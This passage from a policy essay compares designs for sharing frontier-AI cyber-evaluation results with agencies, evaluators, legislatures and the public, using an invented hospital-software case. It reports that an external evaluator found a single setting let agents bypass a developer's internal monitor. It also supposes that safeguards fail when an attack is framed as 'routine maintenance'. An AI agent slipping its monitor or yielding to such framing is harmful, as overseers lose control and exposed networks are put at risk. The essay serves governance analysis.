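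O'Brien and colleagues estimated that the coordinator would need about $8 million a year and 15 staff to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. They wanted reporting deadlines and pointed to a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident. They also wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and for companies that feared lawsuits or leaks.

The plan is meant to give defenders as much time as possible before the public finds out. It would also let the coordinator, and whoever directs the coordinator, control much of what everyone else learns. O'Brien and colleagues wanted an impartial coordinator, but every office on their shortlist belonged to the executive branch.

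*Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) argues that developers should report the precursors of a dangerous capability, the simpler skills it requires, because waiting for the capability itself would be too late. For a model that breaks into networks, the precursors might include using a command line, exploiting one known flaw, and combining several flaws in one attack.

Pistillo and Stix arranged such skills in zones that lead up to a red line, a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. A developer would report each precursor skill to a body such as the UK's AI Security Institute when it first detected the skill. These institutes would alert one another, but only if the recipient could keep the information secure. As a model approached the red line, there would be more warnings, but the institutes would also tighten security and might classify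 the information, so fewer people could read the details.

Pistillo and Stix counted it as an advantage that freedom-of-information laws exempt classified information. After the 2026 records suit, the exemption also looks like a disadvantage. They also liked that most institutes can't regulate, since companies may speak more frankly to a body that can't punish them. But this also means the first outsiders to see a danger couldn't stop it. The zones work best if models gain skills gradually. If a new model jumps several zones at once, the first warning may come no earlier than it does now.

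Governments have since adopted only parts of these plans. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the Biden administration's order on AI, whose reporting rules O'Brien and colleagues had wanted to strengthen. Congress has not created their clearinghouse. The closest equivalent, GOLD EAGLE, handles software flaws rather than evaluation results, and companies take part voluntarily, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*.

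American officials now get some early results through the voluntary federal review and the summaries that state laws require. In Europe, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the AI Act's condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it learns that the model will. Pistillo and Stix considered even two weeks rather late. The European code's risk tiers resemble their zones, but each company defines its own tiers.

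### What embedded evaluators could publish

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, considered what evaluators who work inside a developer should tell the public. Charnock also led the earlier work on three levels of access. The new paper compares four options:

1. Nothing, not even that the review took place.
2. A statement that it took place, with the developer's name, the purpose and the dates.
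3. A summary of the scope, main findings, access, limitations and recommendations.
4. A detailed report, which adds the methods, the evidence and the unanswered questions.

More detail lets readers judge the conclusions for themselves, but it takes longer to prepare and may expose a weakness or a trade secret. It may also make developers less willing to give evaluators access. One compromise is an exit clause, which lets a developer block publication of the findings but not the statement that a review took place.

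Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every three months. The developer could redact sensitive information, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. The evaluators would say whether any redaction affected their conclusions, and would take serious or unresolved concerns to the company's board. Charnock and colleagues want the worst unresolved cases to eventually go to a government body, but they expect developers to resist this while the reviews are voluntary.

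Two early reviews show why access and publication need separate rules. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting let an agent's activity bypass the monitor. It also found a bug that left some agents unmonitored, which Anthropic fixed in less than 24 hours. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, but they could not question the model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the review's scope and terms.

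### Outside assessors and published criteria

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes two changes to Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it. This slightly overstates the director's role, because three departments develop the benchmark, though the NSA belongs to one of them.

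Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres work for the government under long contracts and already have secure buildings and technical staff. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. Federal agencies would still make the final decisions, and the extra assessment would take time.

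The research centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they have little reason to please them. But they must have a long-term strategic relationship with the agency that supports them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. An assessor paid by the Pentagon would be independent of OpenAI but not of the executive branch. It might well catch an honest mistake by the NSA, but it would be badly placed to expose an abuse.

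Published criteria are cheaper and don't depend on the assessor's courage. A proposal from Aspen Digital lists five questions that public rules for early access should answer:

- Who is eligible?
- What must participants do in return?
- In what order do they get access?
- Who coordinates the process?
- Who writes and enforces the rules?

The four writers work for Comcast, which runs communications networks and would be an obvious candidate for early access, but their questions would help rejected applicants as much as Comcast. They point out that no single company knows which software every sector relies on, so a developer choosing partners by itself could leave a whole industry exposed. Early access also burdens infrastructure operators, who must repair more flaws in less time, and the writers think governments may have to help. A small hospital that receives a list of flaws might not have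 anyone to fix them.

### A model that crosses the threshold

Suppose the developer in the hypothetical network test builds a stronger model. Without safeguards, the model solves six of the eight hard networks, two more than the threshold. The version with safeguards solves only one, and the developer plans to release that version in 60 days.

Some of the attacks used a previously unknown flaw in remote-access software that many hospitals run, and the software's maker needs 45 days to write a patch. Also, the safeguarded model succeeded only when a tester described the attack as routine maintenance. If she had tried that wording on the other seven networks, the model would have solved five of the eight and crossed the threshold even with its safeguards on.

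The comparison covers who knows what 1, 30 and 90 days after the test. The government's access period was 90 days in the earlier draft of the American order and 30 days in the final version. David Sacks called the cut a "game changer" because it let companies comply without delaying their releases, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). He added that the 30 days were calendar days.

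The four designs work as follows:

- Developer only. Nobody outside the company gets the result before release.
- One agency. A government agency gets the full result on day 1 and can delay the release. It hires an evaluator, who must keep her findings secret.
- Several recipients. The same agency, an evaluator who does not work for it, and the legislature's audit office all get the full result on day 1. Each may publish a headline finding without asking the others.
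- Public headline. The developer announces on day 1 that the bare model crossed its cyber threshold. The agency and its hired evaluator get the details in confidence, and the scores become public on day 90.

In every design, the developer tells the software's maker about the flaw on day 1, without mentioning the model's scores, and publishes a system card when it releases the model. Any evaluator finds the problem with the wording by day 20, and the agency then delays the release until day 80 so the developer can improve the safeguards. All the entries in the table are assumptions about this invented case.

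| Assumption | Developer only | One agency | Several recipients | Public headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows on day 1 | staff and executives | also a few officials | also the agency, evaluator and audit office | everyone knows the headline; the agency knows the rest |
| Who knows on day 30 | nobody new | also the agency's evaluator | everyone knows that the safeguards failed | the agency's evaluator also knows the details |
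| Who knows on day 90 | everyone can read a card without the bare model's scores | everyone can read a similar card | everyone can read the card and the evaluator's finding | everyone can read the card and the scores |
| Who can check | the company's staff | also the agency and its evaluator | also the agency, evaluator and audit office, separately | also the agency and its evaluator |
| Who can speak | executives; staff at some risk | also the agency's leaders | any recipient, about headline findings | anyone, about the headline |
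| Who can act | executives | also the agency | also the agency and legislature | also the agency, hospitals and customers |
| What could leak | model and logs, from one organisation | model and logs, from three | model and logs, from four | model and logs, from three |

If only the developer knows the test result, it releases the model on day 60. Nobody has lied, and the executives may believe that the safeguards work. But customers soon discover wording that gets past the safeguards. By then the patch has been out for only a couple of weeks, and many hospitals haven't installed it.

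The single agency prevents this, and if its officials are competent and honest, the public may not need to know much more. But the officials might prefer to use the model against foreign networks and let the release go ahead in return for the company's cooperation. In either case, outsiders would see several weeks of silence followed by a reassuring system card.

With several recipients, the agency can't hide the problem as easily, because the evaluator has published her finding by day 30. She withholds the wording, but attackers now know, 15 days before the patch is ready, that an unreleased model is good at breaking into networks and has weak safeguards. They can't use the model yet, but they have more reason to steal it.

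The public headline gives hospitals the earliest warning. They could check their backups and limit remote access from day 1, although the headline doesn't identify the software with the flaw. But the public still depends on the agency to notice the problem with the safeguards. Even the scores on day 90 wouldn't reveal it, because they would show one success in eight but not the wording that produced it. The design also needs a secure way to share the details, set up before the result arrives. Officials lacked one when they tried to restrict the influenza papers.

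The four changes below each start from the one-agency design, which is the closest of these to the American order.

### A duty to state that the test took place

The smallest change is to require the developer to announce, within a week, that it ran a cyber test on an unreleased model and that the agency has the result. When the system card omits the bare model's scores, readers will know that those scores exist, so the developer can't pass for one that never tested, as it could in Dye's model.

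Customers can already ask for something similar. TechTarget's *How the AI Executive Order shifts vendor management strategies* says vendors should be able to state whether they have submitted a model to the federal review. A large bank might get an answer, but a small hospital has less bargaining power and would benefit more from a general rule.

Rivals would learn from the announcement that a new model is coming. Developers also test many versions during training, so a rule that covered every test would produce large numbers of useless notices. The rule could cover only tests that inform a decision to release a model or use it inside the company. It would also need to be paired with a requirement to run tests. The Congressional Research Service mentions a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require certain models to be evaluated before deployment.

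The most serious problem is that the announcement could mislead people. Charnock and colleagues warn that a bare statement may create a false sense of security. "The government has tested this model" sounds like approval, even if the agency's evaluator found that the safeguards don't work. The developer could add that being tested doesn't mean the model passed, but many readers would probably ignore this. The duty therefore seems much more useful if someone is also free to contradict the impression the announcement gives.

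### An evaluator's right to publish

In the one-agency design, the evaluator who discovers the problem with the wording can tell only the agency. If officials ignore her, she cannot lawfully warn anyone else. If she had a right to publish, she could announce that the model crosses the threshold even with its safeguards on, which would make it much harder for the agency or the developer to suppress the finding.

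She might be wrong, since a single alarm is often false, and a mistaken announcement could delay a safe product and damage the company. She might also reveal dangerous details. Giving the developer ten days to correct errors and remove such details would reduce both risks and, in this example, still let her publish by day 30. She would also need to base the announcement on unclassified tests, because a contract with a developer can't protect someone who publishes a state secret.

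If evaluators have a right to publish, developers may refuse access or choose evaluators who rarely publish anything unfavorable. This is a strong objection while access is voluntary. An exit clause that let a developer block an evaluator's findings would weaken the right, but it might keep developers willing to grant access. The public would still learn that the evaluator had carried out a review and when, and journalists could ask why no findings had followed. A law requiring access would stop developers from refusing it, but an agency that chose the evaluators might still pick timid ones.

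### A recipient outside the executive

Even an evaluator with a right to publish may not know what the agency does with the model afterwards. An audit office that answers to the legislature could receive the same results and ask officials how they are using the model. This would make it harder for a president to secretly use a dangerous capability.

This kind of outside review is normal in other fields. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* contrasts the order with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine the records.

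Every additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Suppose each outside body that reads the logs has a 60% chance of noticing the problem with the wording, and each organisation that holds them, including the developer, has a 3% chance of leaking them within 90 days. If these events are independent, and the agency and its hired evaluator count as one body, the combined chances are as follows.

| Outside bodies with the logs | Chance that at least one notices the problem | Chance of a leak |
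|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3% |
| 1 | 60% | 6% |
| 2 | 84% | 9% |
| 3 | 94% | 11% |

The second body adds 24 percentage points to the chance of catching the mistake, and the third adds 10. Each adds about 3 points to the chance of a leak. If a leak does five times as much harm as a missed mistake, only the second body is worth adding on these grounds. If it does ten times as much harm, neither is. The percentages are invented, and two bodies that use the same methods would tend to miss the same things. The main reason for choosing a body outside the executive is that it can object to what officials do, and the calculation leaves this out.

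The audit office may not be able to object publicly, though. If the result is classified, the auditors might have to raise their objection in a closed meeting, and legislators who support the president could decline to act on it. Control would then be nearly as concentrated as before, with a slightly higher risk of a leak. The audit office needs at least the right to tell the public that it has an unresolved concern.

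A foreign government's institute is another possible recipient. Pistillo and Stix suggest that governments could use "tearlines", parts of a secret report that give its substance without revealing sources or methods. The American agency might use a tearline to tell the British institute that a new model can break into well-defended networks, and British hospitals could prepare. But Pistillo and Stix recommend building on existing agreements on classified information, including one between the EU and the UK that forbids the recipient to disclose anything without the sender's written approval. Under similar terms, the British institute could help protect British networks but couldn't publicly contest what the American agency was doing.

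### An expiry date on secrecy

Secrecy often lasts because nobody has to decide to end it. Under an expiry rule, the agency would have to publish the headline finding and the scores on day 90 unless a judge accepted a specific reason for delay. By then, the patch would be 45 days old and the model would already be on sale. The public would learn that the bare model had solved six of the eight hard networks, and could ask the agency what it had done in response.

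This design would add work for officials, who would have to review each result and defend any extension in court. Some hospitals would also still be running the old software on day 90. The agency could follow the Forum's suggestion and link the release of some details to the repair, but it would then have to decide how many customers must install a patch before the danger counts as over.

A more basic objection is that a capability, unlike the flaws Microsoft shares with its partners, stays useful to attackers after customers install a patch. The invented model that found this flaw can probably find others. Anyone who steals the bare model on day 91 can use it just as well as on day 1, and parts of the logs may teach attackers methods that work on other software. This is a good reason to exclude the logs from the rule, but a much weaker reason to exclude the scores, because knowing that the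 model scored six doesn't help an attacker break into anything.

Officials who might have warned hospitals in the first week could also use the expiry date as an excuse to wait the full 90 days. The date should therefore be a deadline, and the agency should have a separate duty to warn people earlier if they can usefully act on the warning. In this case, hospitals could have limited remote access within days, so 90 days of silence would have left them needlessly exposed.
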